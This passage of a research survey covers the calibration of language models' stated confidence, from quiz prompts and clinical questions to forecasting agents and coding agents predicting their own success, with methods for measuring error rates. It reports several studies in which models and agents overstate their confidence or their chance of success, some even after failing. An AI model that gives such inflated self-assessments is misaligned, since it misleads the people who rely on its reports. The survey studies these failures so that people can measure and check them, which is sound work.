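Evidence from 2023 suggested that the right prompt could largely solve the problem. In *Just Ask for Calibration*, Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023) tested ChatGPT, GPT-4, Claude and Llama 2, all of which had been through preference training. The models' stated confidence was generally better calibrated than their own probabilities, estimated by drawing many answers to the same question. On the science questions of SciQ, asking ChatGPT for four guesses with a probability for each, instead of one guess, cut its ECE from 0.234 to 0.065. Asking it to reason step by step first did not help.

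Asking for several guesses probably helps because the model has to divide 100 percent among explicit alternatives. Without that constraint, the total can be far above 100 percent. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues asked about each question's four options one at a time. When the answers appeared to be the model's own, the confidences for a single question added up to between 198 and 315 percent on average, depending on the method.

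Later studies reached different conclusions. As Kim and Kang note, Ni and colleagues found in 2024 that token probabilities did better on less common questions, and Xiong and colleagues found that agreement among repeated answers beat stated confidence. Kim and Kang used the one-guess prompt from Tian and colleagues on five open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Stated confidence had an average ECE of 0.433, worse than the roughly 0.3 for token probabilities. The models were different and the prompt did not ask for four guesses, so this does not refute the 2023 result, but it shows that the advantage of stated confidence does not automatically carry over to another model.

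The comparison between stated confidence and token probabilities also depends on what text precedes the answer when researchers measure the probabilities. In Kim and Kang's experiment, stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.702 regardless of that text. Token probabilities had a lower AUROC, 0.568, after a bare question and a higher one, 0.757, after the prompt that had produced the answers. In 8 of the 20 combinations of model and question set, changing the text changed which signal was better, by enough to rule out chance.

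The measured error rate also depends on the grading rule. On 15 of those combinations, Kim and Kang first accepted any answer that contained the reference answer or was part of it, then regraded the same answers, requiring an exact match. Measured accuracy fell by 10.6 points. If a model gave every answer a confidence of 90 percent or more, that change alone would raise its high-confidence error rate by 10.6 points.

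### Reasoning before the number

Tian and colleagues found no benefit from step-by-step reasoning, but they tested models that predate those trained to reason at length. Podolak and Verma (2025), in *Read Your Own Mind*, tested a 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 on 270 questions about facts and mathematics. They cut off its reasoning at a set length or, if it stopped early, added the word "Wait" to make it continue. The model then gave an answer and stated its confidence.

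Without reasoning, the model got about 40 percent of the questions right, and its confidence had an AUROC of 0.56, barely better than chance. With a few hundred tokens of reasoning, accuracy rose to 63 percent and AUROC to 0.80, which made the confidence much more useful for deciding which answers to check. But the model was still overconfident. Its confidence averaged about 95 percent on right answers and about 80 percent on wrong ones, which works out to around 89 percent overall, some 26 points above its accuracy.

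More right answers explain only part of the improvement. On the 126 questions about facts, 200 tokens of reasoning hardly changed accuracy, which went from 51 to 53 percent, but AUROC rose from 0.66 to 0.84. Podolak and Verma think that the model considers alternative answers as it reasons and that its stated confidence summarises how much those answers disagree. A second model that read only the reasoning could predict similar confidences, which supports this view. Measuring the disagreement among ten short answers to each question, drawn without any reasoning, did even better, with an AUROC of 0.88 over all 270 questions. The ten answers took about as much text as 200 tokens of reasoning.

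Podolak and Verma conclude that the model has no hidden estimate of its uncertainty to report, which seems to conflict with Miao and Ungar's finding. The two are compatible if the activations contain the information but the model can't express it as a number without first writing out alternatives. The experiments used different models, so neither settles the question for the other's model.

Mei and colleagues, by contrast, found that more reasoning made models more overconfident. They varied the effort of models that were already reasoning, whereas the largest gain in Podolak and Verma's experiment came from going from no reasoning to some. They also looked mainly at calibration, while Podolak and Verma looked mainly at discrimination. The first few hundred tokens of reasoning may reveal a model's doubts and further reasoning may remove them, but nobody has shown this on a single model with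 both measures.

### Wording, scale and missing numbers

Small changes in how a prompt asks for confidence usually change the ranking of answers by confidence only slightly. *Look It Up* (2025) compared two ways of asking GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet for a confidence between 0 and 1 on 100 questions, and the results had a correlation of 0.84 to 0.88. In *Calibration Is Not Enough* (2026), changing the scale or single words also had little effect. Prompts that offered a choice of verbal expressions changed the results more, especially for models with up to 32 billion parameters.

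A rule based on the 90 percent cutoff can give different results under two wordings even when their confidence numbers are highly correlated. In the example of the 1,000 answers, the numbers from the first two wordings correlate perfectly because one set is always five points below the other, yet the error rate in the band is 16 percent under one and 8 percent under the other. A cutoff is especially sensitive to such shifts because models use so few numbers. Dai and Wang (2026), in *Beyond 0–100*, found that the three most common values made up between 78 and 92 percent of all responses on the usual scale. If one of those values is exactly 90, a one-point shift can move a large share of the answers out of the band. In the same study, a scale from 0 to 20 improved discrimination, after allowing for accuracy, across the six main models tested.

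Whether a model gives a readable confidence can depend on how the prompt is worded. For *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (May 2026), Karmakar and Chatterjee tested open models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. They wrote five variants of the prompt for each of five benchmarks, ran 500 questions per combination, and used a follow-up message to ask for the model's confidence. With a simple paraphrase of the task, Mistral-7B gave a readable confidence for one of the 500 questions in a sentiment test (0.2 percent). On two other benchmarks, the shares were 0.6 and 4.6 percent. With other variants, the same model sometimes gave a readable number every time.

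Answers without a readable number fall outside the high-confidence band, so an error rate calculated from the rest describes only the answers for which the prompt worked. Averaging over prompt variants hides this problem. Mistral-7B would then appear to give a number 60 to 70 percent of the time, even though one prompt almost never produced one.

When the numbers were readable, how overconfident the models were depended heavily on the task. On the ten-option questions of MMLU-Pro, the five main models stated confidences 60 to 78 points above their accuracy. Mistral-7B was right 27.5 percent of the time, with an ECE of 0.707. If it was overconfident at every level, its average confidence was about 98 percent, and its high-confidence error rate was between 66 and 88 percent. Asking for confidence in a separate message did not prevent this overconfidence, and all five models were also overconfident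 when the prompt was reworded to request a percentage instead of a decimal. On the four easier benchmarks, stated confidence was often about as well calibrated as token probabilities, and sometimes better.

A change in the prompt can also cause correct answers to be scored as wrong. In one variant, Karmakar and Chatterjee asked the models to reason before answering science questions from ARC, but the scoring program still read only the first character of each reply. Average accuracy appeared to fall from 80 to 14 percent, because many replies now began with a word such as "Let" or "First". When the researchers searched the same replies for the final answer, accuracy was 76 percent. If a model with these average scores had stated at least 90 percent confidence in every answer, its high-confidence error rate would have been 86 percent under the first scoring method and 24 percent under the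 second.

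## Studies in professional fields, forecasting and agent tasks

A team that has measured a model's error rate on quiz questions may want to use the same figure for contracts, diagnoses or code. In *Revisiting Epistemic Markers in Confidence Estimation*, Liu, Zong and colleagues (2025) tested whether such measurements carry over, though they used phrases such as "fairly certain" rather than percentages. They gave GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and five open models questions from seven data sets, which covered general knowledge, school arithmetic, common sense, medical exams, law and other subjects.

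For each model and data set, the researchers counted how often answers containing a given phrase were right. On one set of yes-or-no questions, GPT-4o used "fairly certain" in 31 answers and got 20 of them right, an accuracy of 64.5 percent. They then used these accuracies as the model's confidence on other questions. The average expected calibration error (ECE) was 8.2 points on a 100-point scale for new questions from the same data set, and 17.7 points for questions from a different one.

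The models' stated percentages, without any correction, had an average ECE of 16.6 points. This was slightly lower than the average ECE from using accuracies measured on a different data set, and the same was true for six of the seven models individually. For GPT-4o, the stated percentages even had a lower ECE (7.6 points) than the phrase accuracies measured on the same data set (8.6).

The accuracy of a phrase mostly followed the model's overall accuracy on the data set, with an average correlation of 0.76, which is roughly what the odds formula predicts. But the order of the phrases also changed between data sets. Their rank correlation averaged only 0.21, so a phrase that went with more accurate answers in one data set could go with less accurate ones in another. Small samples don't explain the low correlation, because the average stayed at 0.21 when Liu and colleagues kept only phrases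 that occurred at least 100 times.

The second problem may be milder for percentages because they have a fixed order, but the first still applies. Gemini 2.5 Flash stated the same average confidence on two quiz benchmarks, but its high-confidence answers were at least three times as likely to be wrong on one as on the other.

### Medical and legal questions

The error rate can vary just as much between tasks within one profession. In *Mind the Gap*, Testoni and Calixto (2025) tested ten open models on 1,810 multiple-choice questions from 11 clinical specialties, also sorted by question type. A 70-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 correctly answered 86 percent of questions about diagnostic tests, 84 percent about diagnoses and 63 percent about procedures and operations. If it had stated at least 90 percent confidence in every answer, its high-confidence error rate would have been 14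 percent on diagnostic tests, lower than the rule of thumb predicts, and 37 percent on procedures, higher than the rule predicts.

The differences between specialties look even larger. The same model scored between 83 and 93 percent in ten specialties but only 31 percent in speech-language pathology, where guessing among the four options would give 25 percent. Every other model did about as badly there, from a small Llama model with 3 billion parameters (28.5 percent) to GPT-4.1 (31 percent), which Testoni and Calixto tested separately. Faults in the answer key are a likely explanation, since models of such different ability all scored near chance.

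The study mostly measured confidence by drawing ten answers to each question and treating the model as confident if they matched. This worked better than asking the model for a number after it had answered. The breakdowns by specialty and question type use only agreement between answers, which separated right answers from wrong ones less well on the harder question types. If stated confidence weakens in the same way, the high-confidence error rate would rise on hard clinical questions because models give more wrong answers and a larger share of those wrong answers pass the 90 percent cutoff.

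*Self-Reported Confidence of Large Language Models in Gastroenterology* (2025) grouped questions by the share of human test-takers who answered them correctly. On questions that were harder for people, the models were less accurate, but their stated confidence hardly changed. This is the hard-easy effect again, and a fairly clean case because the difficulty ratings came from people rather than from the models' own answers.

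*Confidence-Based Adaptive Retrieval Fails Where It Matters Most* (2026) examined software that looks up medical literature only when a model's confidence is low. This saves time if low confidence identifies the questions where the model needs the literature. On MedXpertQA, a set of specialist-level questions, confidence separated right from wrong answers hardly better than chance. Looking up literature for every question gave 26.0 percent accuracy, substantially better than doing so only when confidence was low. If accuracy is 26 percent and confidence is unrelated to correctness, about 74 percent of the answers above any confidence cutoff are wrong.

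Five methods of correcting the confidence scores also failed on the specialist questions. One estimated how much these questions differed from those in MedQA, an easier medical exam. It easily distinguished the two sets, but knowing that a question comes from the harder set isn't enough to tell whether the model will answer it correctly. According to the paper, a system validated on an easy benchmark can look more reliable than it will be in specialist use.

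The study of Indian contract cases by John and colleagues asked chatbots how confident they were. Meta AI was wrong with high confidence in 32 percent of all 60 cases, so its error rate among high-confidence verdicts was at least 32 percent. ChatGPT running GPT-5.2 gave four wrong verdicts with high confidence, so its error rate among such verdicts would reach 20 percent only if it had been that confident in 20 cases or fewer. Sixty cases is a small sample, but the two products differed enough on the same cases that a single figure for "legal questions" would mislead users of at least one of them.

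### Forecasts of real events

A model can't have memorised the answer to a forecasting question, because nobody knows it yet. Research led by the psychologist Trent Cash, published in 2025 and described by Carnegie Mellon University, included forecasts of American football games and Academy Award winners alongside trivia and a sketch-guessing game. People and four chatbots both tended to overestimate in advance how many items they would get right. When asked afterwards how many they had got right, people lowered their estimates, though not by enough. The chatbots didn't, and if anything they became more overconfident. In the sketch game, Gemini's estimate of its score rose from 10 out of 20 beforehand to more than 14 afterwards, even though it had done very poorly.

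The researchers collected the data over two years from successive versions of ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude, so the pattern was not limited to one release. But an estimated score of 10 out of 20 is an average confidence of 50 percent over a whole test, so it doesn't show how often answers given at 90 percent or above were wrong. The clearest example also comes from interpreting drawings, which has little to do with predicting events.

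Schwarz (2026), in *Some rare examples of AIs being underconfident*, reports errors that seem to come from underconfidence. Expert forecasters audited 130 of the worst forecasts by an agent that used Claude Opus 4.6 and search tools to do its own research. One question was whether more than 1.3 million people would vote in New York's 2025 mayoral election. The agent found that 1.1 million had voted in the primary and that general elections had historically drawn 1.22 times as many voters, which gives 1.34 million. It then dismissed the ratio as unstable and put the probability at 25 percent, but more than 2 million people voted.

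In two of Schwarz's other examples, the agent gave an 8 percent chance to a United Nations ceasefire resolution that the Security Council later adopted, and a 10 percent chance to direct contact between the American and Venezuelan governments, which also happened. Schwarz calls these forecasts underconfident because the agent had identified the right course of events and then discounted it. Under the rule of thumb, though, they are high-confidence errors, because giving an event an 8 percent chance means being 92 percent confident that it won't happen. A test of the rule on yes-or-no forecasts therefore has to count those at 10 percent or below together with those at 90 percent or above.

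In his fourth example, the agent was too confident in the ordinary sense. It gave an 85 percent chance that the Argentine peso would fall by the amount the question required, but the peso fell by less. All four examples came from a list of the agent's worst forecasts, so they can't show how common either kind of error is. On the full set of 1,417 questions, FutureSearch, the company where Schwarz works, gives the agent a Brier score of 0.131, better than agents built on Gemini 3.1 Pro (0.143) and GPT-5.4 (0.151). Answering 50 percent every time would score 0.25.

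Results for more recent models are mixed. In *rTaste* (2026), research agents designed small experiments, registered possible outcomes in advance, and estimated how likely each was. Four models, including GPT-6 Astra, overestimated how often the outcomes would occur, while Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Opus 5.5 underestimated it. Designing the experiment did not measurably improve a model's forecasts, which were about as good when the same model saw only the source paper and the registered plans.

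Wang, Wang and Deng (2026), in *Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows*, used 287 questions about events after 1 July 2026, such as whether British economic growth in the second quarter would exceed the 0.6 percent initially reported for the first. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 forecast about equally well, with Brier scores that work out to 0.173 and 0.181. Their ECEs differed more, at 0.058 and 0.110. Astra's ECE is consistent with perfect calibration, because chance alone can produce an ECE of about 0.06 with 287 forecasts.

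The models made many bad forecasts even though they were well calibrated on average. On 76 of the questions, the eight models with search tools did worse on average than if they had answered 50 percent, both with and without those tools. Some of these mistakes came from published sources, which can all be wrong even when their agreement gives an agent good reason to be confident. Before one film opened, for example, every published forecast of its takings was too high, and the agents' searches returned those forecasts.

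### How many forecasts a test needs

A single outcome can't show that a forecaster was wrong to say 90 percent, because well-calibrated forecasts at that level still fail one time in ten. Even 20 forecasts provide only weak evidence. A perfectly calibrated forecaster who makes 20 independent forecasts at 90 percent has a 13 percent chance of getting at least four wrong, an error rate of 20 percent or more. With 100 forecasts, the chance of an error rate that high drops to about 0.2 percent.

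The number of forecasts needed depends on how small a difference the study must detect. To have an 80 percent chance of distinguishing a calibrated forecaster's 6 percent error rate from a 20 percent rate, a study needs roughly 40 forecasts in the high-confidence band. Distinguishing 6 percent from 10 percent takes more than 300. Most forecasts of uncertain events are far from 0 or 100 percent, so the full set must be much larger. If one forecast in five falls in the band, the 287 questions used by Wang and colleagues yield about 57 usable forecasts, which is enough for the first comparison but far too few for the second.

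These numbers hold only if the events are independent, and often they aren't. The peso rallied because President Javier Milei's party won Argentina's midterm election. Ten questions about Argentina that autumn might all have depended on that result, and a forecaster who misjudged it could have got all ten wrong. Counting them as ten separate mistakes would exaggerate the evidence of overconfidence.

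*FIFA World Cup 2026 as a Contamination-Free Benchmark for LLM Forecasting Agents* (2026) compared agents built on Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok over 104 matches. All four were underconfident: the results they favoured happened more often than their stated probabilities implied. This is closer to one finding than four, because the agents mostly picked the same results, and favourites did unusually well in that tournament. The agents' ECEs, between 0.068 and 0.116, are also not far above what chance would produce with so few matches.

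Forecasts take time to check as well. In the set used by Wang and colleagues, the typical question closed about two months after the forecast date, and some took six. They avoided the wait by posing questions as of a past date and letting the agents search only material published before it. This works only for models whose training ended before that date, since a model trained later might have learned the result in training. A company testing how well its current model forecasts its own sales can't use this method unless it kept records of what was known at the time.

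### One claim or ten

A quiz answer is usually one claim. A medical summary or a market report may contain dozens, and a confidence that is reasonable for each claim is far too high for the whole. If ten claims are independent and each is 95 percent likely to be right, the probability that all ten are right is

$$0.95^{10} \approx 0.60$$

If a perfectly calibrated model writes documents with ten independent claims, each marked "95 percent", about two in five documents will contain at least one error, which matters to a reader who relies on the whole document.

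When each of a document's ten claims has a 95 percent chance of being right, the chance that the whole document is free of errors depends on how the errors are related. If a single misunderstanding is the only source of error and makes all ten claims wrong, 95 percent of documents are free of errors. If no document ever contains more than one error, 50 percent are. The probability always lies between 50 and 95 percent, and it is about 60 percent if the errors are independent.

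At the error rates in the rule of thumb, a long answer is much more likely to contain an error than a single claim is. If 25 percent of high-confidence claims are wrong and the errors are independent, only about 6 percent of ten-claim documents are entirely right. The error rate per document is then almost four times the rate per claim, and both are correct, so a published figure is of little use unless readers know whether it counts claims or documents. For a ten-claim document to have a 90 percent chance of being entirely right, each claim would need about a 99 percent chance of being right.

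### Agents that predict their own success

Coding agents work on long tasks that are usually scored as a whole. The agent reads a description of a fault, searches the program, edits several files and submits a change, known as a patch, which either passes the tests or fails. A single uncorrected mistake is often enough to fail, but an agent can notice and repair some of its mistakes, so multiplying the success rates of the steps would underestimate its chance of success.

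Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, randomly selected 100 such tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark where solutions change 107 lines in four files on average. GPT-5.2-Codex, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 each attempted the tasks. A second agent built on the same model estimated the probability of success at one of several points. Before the attempt, it could read the program but not run or change anything. After the attempt, it saw the finished patch, and in another version it was also told to look for bugs in the patch before giving its estimate.

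| Model | Tasks solved | Estimate before the attempt | Estimate after it | Estimate after looking for bugs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 70% | 73% | 61% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 99% | 77% | 62% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 64% | 61% | 47% |

Most of these averages are below 90 percent, so they measure the overconfidence gap rather than the error rate at high confidence. The exception is Gemini's estimates before the attempt, which averaged 99 percent. Nearly all of them must have been in the high-confidence band to produce that average. Gemini solved only 22 percent of the tasks, so roughly 75 to 90 percent of the estimates in the band must have been wrong. Kaddour and colleagues plot a similar result, with about 20 percent success where Gemini's predictions were near 100 percent. That means an error rate of about 80 percent, around three times the rate in the rule of thumb.

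Low accuracy accounts for much of this. If a model solves 22 percent of tasks, its high-confidence error rate would be 25 percent only if it gave successful attempts a confidence of 90 percent or more at about 11 times the rate of failed ones. None of the models came close to separating successes from failures that well. For confidence stated after the attempt, the AUROC was 0.58 for GPT, 0.55 for Claude and 0.51 for Gemini, where 0.5 is chance.

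All three models separated successes from failures slightly better before the attempt than after seeing the patch, with AUROCs beforehand of 0.62, 0.64 and 0.53. Chance could produce differences this small on 100 tasks. One case suggests how a patch might mislead. Before an attempt to change a web browser's dark mode, the agent put the chance of success at 45 percent because it doubted that anyone could find the right internal setting without outside documentation. After seeing a tidy patch, the reviewing agent raised the estimate to 82 percent, but the patch failed.

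Estimates made partway through a task were no more reliable. Claude's confidence fell from 58 percent a quarter of the way through to 17 percent three quarters of the way through, by which point it was underconfident. It fell about as much on tasks that succeeded as on tasks that failed, so stopping the agent whenever its confidence dropped would have ended successful tasks as well as failing ones.

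#### Asking for bugs

Telling the reviewing agent to look for bugs lowered the estimates by 12 to 15 points and gave the best calibration of the methods tested for each model. For GPT, the estimates fell by about the same amount on successful and failed patches, so the instruction lowered the agent's confidence without helping it tell them apart. A statistical correction of GPT's original estimates gave a much lower ECE (0.01 against 0.30). Claude's estimates fell by 16 points on failed patches and 8 on successful ones, and Gemini's by 18 and 5, so these agents apparently did find some bugs. With so few tasks, neither model's difference between failed and successful patches is statistically reliable.

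In one case, the ordinary reviewer judged a one-line patch for a library catalogue sensible and gave it an 85 percent chance of working. The reviewer told to find faults traced the new field through the program, found that a later function would drop it from the output, and gave the patch, which did fail, a 25 percent chance. The extra checking roughly doubled the cost, from $0.23 to $0.52 per task, still far less than a person's time on a broken patch would cost. Even with this checking, 45 percent of the estimates on failed tasks were 70 percent or higher, down from 72 percent with the ordinary review.

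In a small test on 25 tasks, models were overconfident whether they reviewed their own patches or another model's. Chat models are more confident in answers that appear to be their own, and GPT rated its own patches 23 points higher than Gemini's. But Gemini rated GPT's patches 19 points higher than its own. Agreement between models was not a sign of accuracy either. Before the attempts, all three models made the same prediction, success or failure, on 87 percent of the tasks, but only 13 percent of those shared predictions were right.

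These models date from late 2025 and early 2026, and Kaddour and colleagues chose a benchmark on which the best models of the time failed more than half the time. A newer agent, or one given routine faults to fix, might be wrong far less often at the same stated confidence.

#### Learning from failure

In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (2025), Barkan, Black and Sourbut asked Llama, GPT and Claude models to predict their success on 1,140 short Python tasks before trying them. The models were all overconfident again, even though this work was easier, but most could predict which tasks they would solve better than chance. More capable Claude models were less overconfident than weaker ones, but the GPT and Llama models showed no such trend.

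The researchers then had ten models work through tasks from SWE-bench Verified, an easier relative of SWE-bench Pro, and asked for a new estimate after every action. Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked, the opposite of what Claude Opus 4.5 did in the other study. This might be because the models here rated their own chances, whereas Kaddour and colleagues had a separate agent read the record of the work. The models and tasks also differed, though, so the cause can't be determined from this comparison. Models with reasoning switched on were no better at predicting success than the others.

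Cash's chatbots did not lower their estimates after doing badly. Barkan and colleagues gave models a better chance to learn by telling them the result each time. They offered each model nine tasks, one after another. The model could decline a task, or accept it and gain a dollar for solving it or lose a dollar for failing. The researchers chose tasks so that each model could solve half of them, so accepting every task would earn nothing on average.

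Some models learned to decline more offers. By the fifth offer, Claude Sonnet 3.5 was accepting only about half the time, and its profits rose. It had become more cautious but no better at telling which tasks it could solve, and its stated probability of success fell much less than its acceptance rate. GPT-4.1's estimates and decisions changed little, and its profit stayed near zero. At the ninth offer, every model tested still put its average chance of success above 50 percent, even though it could solve only half of the preceding tasks.

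## Measuring the error rate on one's own task

Published error rates for high-confidence answers range from a few percent to about 80 percent, depending on the model and the task, so the surest way to learn the rate for a particular use is to count the errors there. Suppose a shop uses a language model to decide whether the warranty covers returned goods, and asks it for a confidence from 0 to 100 with each decision. The manager wants to know how many of the decisions at 90 or above are wrong.

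The manager first settles on the model version, reasoning setting, prompt and confidence scale, since changing any of these, even just the wording of the prompt, can change the error rate. The sample should then be drawn at random from real returns rather than from complaints, since few customers complain about a refund they shouldn't have had. Only decisions with a stated confidence of 90 or above count towards the rate, so the shop can run the model on many returns and pay an expert to judge only those decisions.

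The expert should not see the model's confidence, because a 98 beside a doubtful decision encourages leniency. If software does the grading, a person should check the answers it marks wrong. In *Screen Before You Interpret*, Cacioli (2026) found that string matching had marked 168 free-text answers wrong, although nearly half were right (83 by one regrading and 73 by a stricter one). Some differed from the answer key only in how they wrote H₂O. The same program also accepted 2.7141 where the key gave 2.7183.

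The manager should leave refusals and missing numbers out of the calculation but report how many there were. In another of Cacioli's data sets, the software had entered a confidence of 50 whenever it found none in the reply. These entries made up 980 of the 1,500 values recorded for the open model GPT-oss-120B.

The result holds only for the model, prompt and kind of case tested. Error rates transfer badly between tasks, so the shop needs a new sample whenever it switches to a new model version, edits the prompt or adds a product line. Even without such a change, it should keep sending a small random share of its unchecked decisions to the expert. If it reviews only the decisions it doubts, it won't learn how often the confident ones are wrong.

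### How many answers it takes

Suppose the expert finds 15 errors among 60 decisions in the band. The observed rate is 25 percent, but another 60 decisions would give a somewhat different figure. The Wilson interval gives a range of plausible true rates. For an observed rate $\hat p$ in $n$ answers it is

$$\frac{\hat p + \frac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n}+\frac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1+\frac{z^2}{n}}$$

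with $z = 1.96$ for 95 percent confidence. Here it runs from about 16 to 37 percent, which covers the whole range of the rule of thumb and a good deal on either side. With 5 errors in 20 it would run from 11 to 47 percent. The formula also behaves sensibly when errors are rare. If the expert finds none in 60, the interval still reaches up to 6 percent, whereas the simpler textbook formula would give a range of zero width.

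To estimate a rate near 25 percent to within $d = 0.05$, the shop needs about

$$n \approx \frac{z^2\,\hat p(1-\hat p)}{d^2} = \frac{3.84 \times 0.1875}{0.0025} \approx 290$$

answers in the band. If 60 percent of all decisions fall in the band, that means running the model on about 480 returns. Halving the margin to 2.5 points takes four times as many. As with forecasts, these formulas assume that errors are independent.

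Expected calibration error (ECE) has no interval this simple. Sun, Chaudhari and colleagues (2026), in *A Confidence Interval for the ℓ2 Expected Calibration Error*, note that the usual binned estimate can be biased and highly variable. A common remedy, the bootstrap, recalculates the estimate on many random resamples of the data, but in their simulations its intervals contained the true value less often than they should, especially for models with little calibration error. They derive a better interval for a version of ECE that squares the errors, but for a decision about answers given with 90 percent confidence or more, counting the wrong answers is easier and more directly relevant.

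### The rule as a starting estimate

Before the shop has many judged decisions, the rule of thumb can fill in for the missing data. The Beta distribution does this conveniently because its two parameters act like counts. A Beta(5, 15) prior treats the rule as if the shop had already seen 5 errors and 15 right decisions, so its mean is 25 percent. After $k$ errors in $n$ real decisions, the estimate is

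$$\frac{5 + k}{20 + n}$$

Suppose the expert finds 4 errors in 60, a raw rate of 6.7 percent. The estimate is then 9/80, or about 11 percent, with a 95 percent interval from about 5 to 19 percent.

The prior's weight, here 20, should depend on how much error rates vary among comparable tasks. If those rates have mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\tau$, the weight should be $\mu(1-\mu)/\tau^2 - 1$. With a mean of 25 percent, a standard deviation of 9 or 10 points gives a weight of about 20, and a standard deviation of 19 or 20 points gives about 4.

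| Prior | Weight | 95% range before any data | Estimate after 4 errors in 60 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beta(1, 3) | 4 | 1–71% | 8% |
| Beta(5, 15) | 20 | 9–46% | 11% |
| Beta(50, 150) | 200 | 19–31% | 21% |

Published results favour a light prior. Beta(5, 15) gives only a 1 percent chance of an error rate above 50 percent, yet Gemini 3 Pro's forecasts of its own success at coding were wrong far more than 50 percent of the time. For an unfamiliar or difficult task, a prior weight near 4 is safer. The heaviest prior in the table would take hundreds of judged decisions to overcome.

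Sometimes the data contradict the rule so clearly that the shop should stop using it. If the true rate were 20 percent, the low end of the rule's range, a sample of 60 would contain four or fewer errors only about 0.4 percent of the time. The 11 percent estimate therefore still gives weight to a rule that has probably failed on this task, and the raw 6.7 percent, with its interval of 3 to 16 percent, is the better guide. For a sample of 60 decisions, a workable policy is to drop the rule if there are five or fewer errors, or 26 or more. Each of these results would occur in at most about 2 percent of samples if the true rate were within the rule's range.

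Task accuracy can rule out a high-confidence error rate above 10 percent even sooner. For example, the rate can't be that high if the model is right on 95 percent of all returns and at least half of them are in the high-confidence band.

### When a check is worth its price

Suppose a wrong decision costs the shop 40 dollars, and an employee can check a decision for 6 dollars and always catches the error. Skipping the check costs $40 \times E_{90}$ dollars per decision on average, so checking pays whenever

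$$E_{90} > \frac{6}{40} = 15\%$$

Suppose an error costs 40 dollars and a check that prevents it costs 6. A manager who takes a stated 90 percent at face value expects a 10 percent error rate and a loss of 4 dollars per decision, and so skips the check. A manager who follows the rule of thumb expects a 25 percent error rate and a loss of 10 dollars per decision, and so checks. If the rule is right, skipping the checks on 1,000 decisions costs 10,000 dollars in errors, while checking them all costs 6,000. If the true error rate is 11 percent, the checks still cost 6,000 dollars but prevent only about 4,400 in losses.

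The estimate only has to be precise enough to show whether the error rate is above or below the threshold. With 15 errors in 60, the interval of 16 to 37 percent is wide, but it lies entirely above the 15 percent threshold, so the shop can start checking without judging another 230 decisions. With 4 errors in 60 and the Beta(5, 15) prior, there is about a 14 percent chance that the true rate exceeds the threshold. Skipping the checks is the better choice in that case, though a larger sample might be worth the extra work if the shop handles many returns.

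The threshold rises to about 19 percent if employees catch only 80 percent of the errors. For an expensive laptop, where a wrong decision costs 400 dollars, it falls to 1.5 percent. The shop should then check even answers given with 95 percent confidence, because 5 percent of them would be wrong even if the model were perfectly calibrated.

### The Behavioral Alignment Score

A developer choosing a model for many customers may not know each customer's costs. In *BAS*, Wu, Gustafsson and colleagues (2026) designed the Behavioral Alignment Score for this situation. It uses the scoring rule that Kalai and colleagues proposed for benchmarks. Accepting a right answer earns 1 point, accepting a wrong one loses $t/(1-t)$ points and abstaining earns nothing, so accepting is worthwhile if the answer's chance of being right is at least $t$. In the shop, skipping the check saves 6 dollars on a right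 decision and loses 34 on a wrong one (40 minus the 6 saved). The loss is 5.67 times the gain, which makes $t$ 0.85, the same threshold as before.

The score averages the result over all values of $t$ from 0 to 1. Since a user accepts an answer with stated confidence $s$ only if $s \ge t$, only thresholds up to $s$ contribute:

$$U = \begin{cases} \displaystyle\int_0^s 1\,dt = s & \text{if the answer is right}\\[2mm] \displaystyle-\int_0^s \frac{t}{1-t}\,dt = s + \ln(1-s) & \text{if it is wrong}\end{cases}$$

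At a stated confidence of 90 percent, a right answer gains 0.90 points and a wrong one loses 1.40. At 99 percent, a wrong answer loses 3.62. If a quarter of a model's answers are wrong, it averages 0.32 points by stating 90 percent every time and −0.16 by stating 99. The highest average it can get with a single number is 0.40, by stating its actual accuracy of 75 percent. A negative score means that, on average over the thresholds, users would do better to ignore the model.

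A wrong answer given with 100 percent confidence would lose infinitely many points, so anyone using the score has to cap confidence below 100 percent. A wrong answer at the cap loses 3.6 points if the cap is 99 percent and 5.9 if it is 99.9 percent. *Confidence Reasoning Graphs* (2026), which applies the score to agents, notes that a single failed run with near-certain confidence can dominate the average.

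Wu and colleagues tested 12 models from the generation of GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1. All scored above zero on MedQA, which has medical exam questions, and below zero on SimpleQA, which has short factual questions. On SimpleQA, Llama 3.3 and a medium-sized Mistral model had nearly the same ECE (0.681 and 0.688), but Llama scored −2.97 and Mistral −1.26, because more of Llama's wrong answers came with a confidence near 100. Asking Llama for three candidate answers with a probability for each raised its score to −0.25 and changed its accuracy little.

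The shop knows its threshold is 85 percent, so an average over every possible threshold is of little use to it. It should calculate what each model would cost at that threshold. Wu and colleagues allow for this by letting users weight the thresholds that matter to them.

### Whether models act on their own confidence

The manager might prefer to tell the model how serious an error is and let it decide when to ask for help. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, January 2026) reported that this works badly. The prompts in the study gave 1 point for a right answer and 0 for abstaining, and deducted $\lambda$ points for a wrong answer, with $\lambda$ as high as 100. Under this rule, answering raises the expected score only when confidence is above $\lambda/(1+\lambda)$, which is 91 percent for a penalty of 10 and 99 percent for 100.

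The models, which included Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5-mini, kept answering almost everything as the penalty rose, and their stated confidence hardly changed. Telling them to use that confidence when deciding whether to answer made almost no difference. The researchers then applied the threshold themselves, discarding every answer whose stated confidence was too low. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, this improved the results of all ten models at penalties of 10 or more. GPT-5-mini's normalised score rose from −0.54 to −0.09.

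All ten scores were still below zero, the score a model would get by never answering. The outside threshold fixed the models' failure to act on their confidence but did not reduce their inflated confidence.

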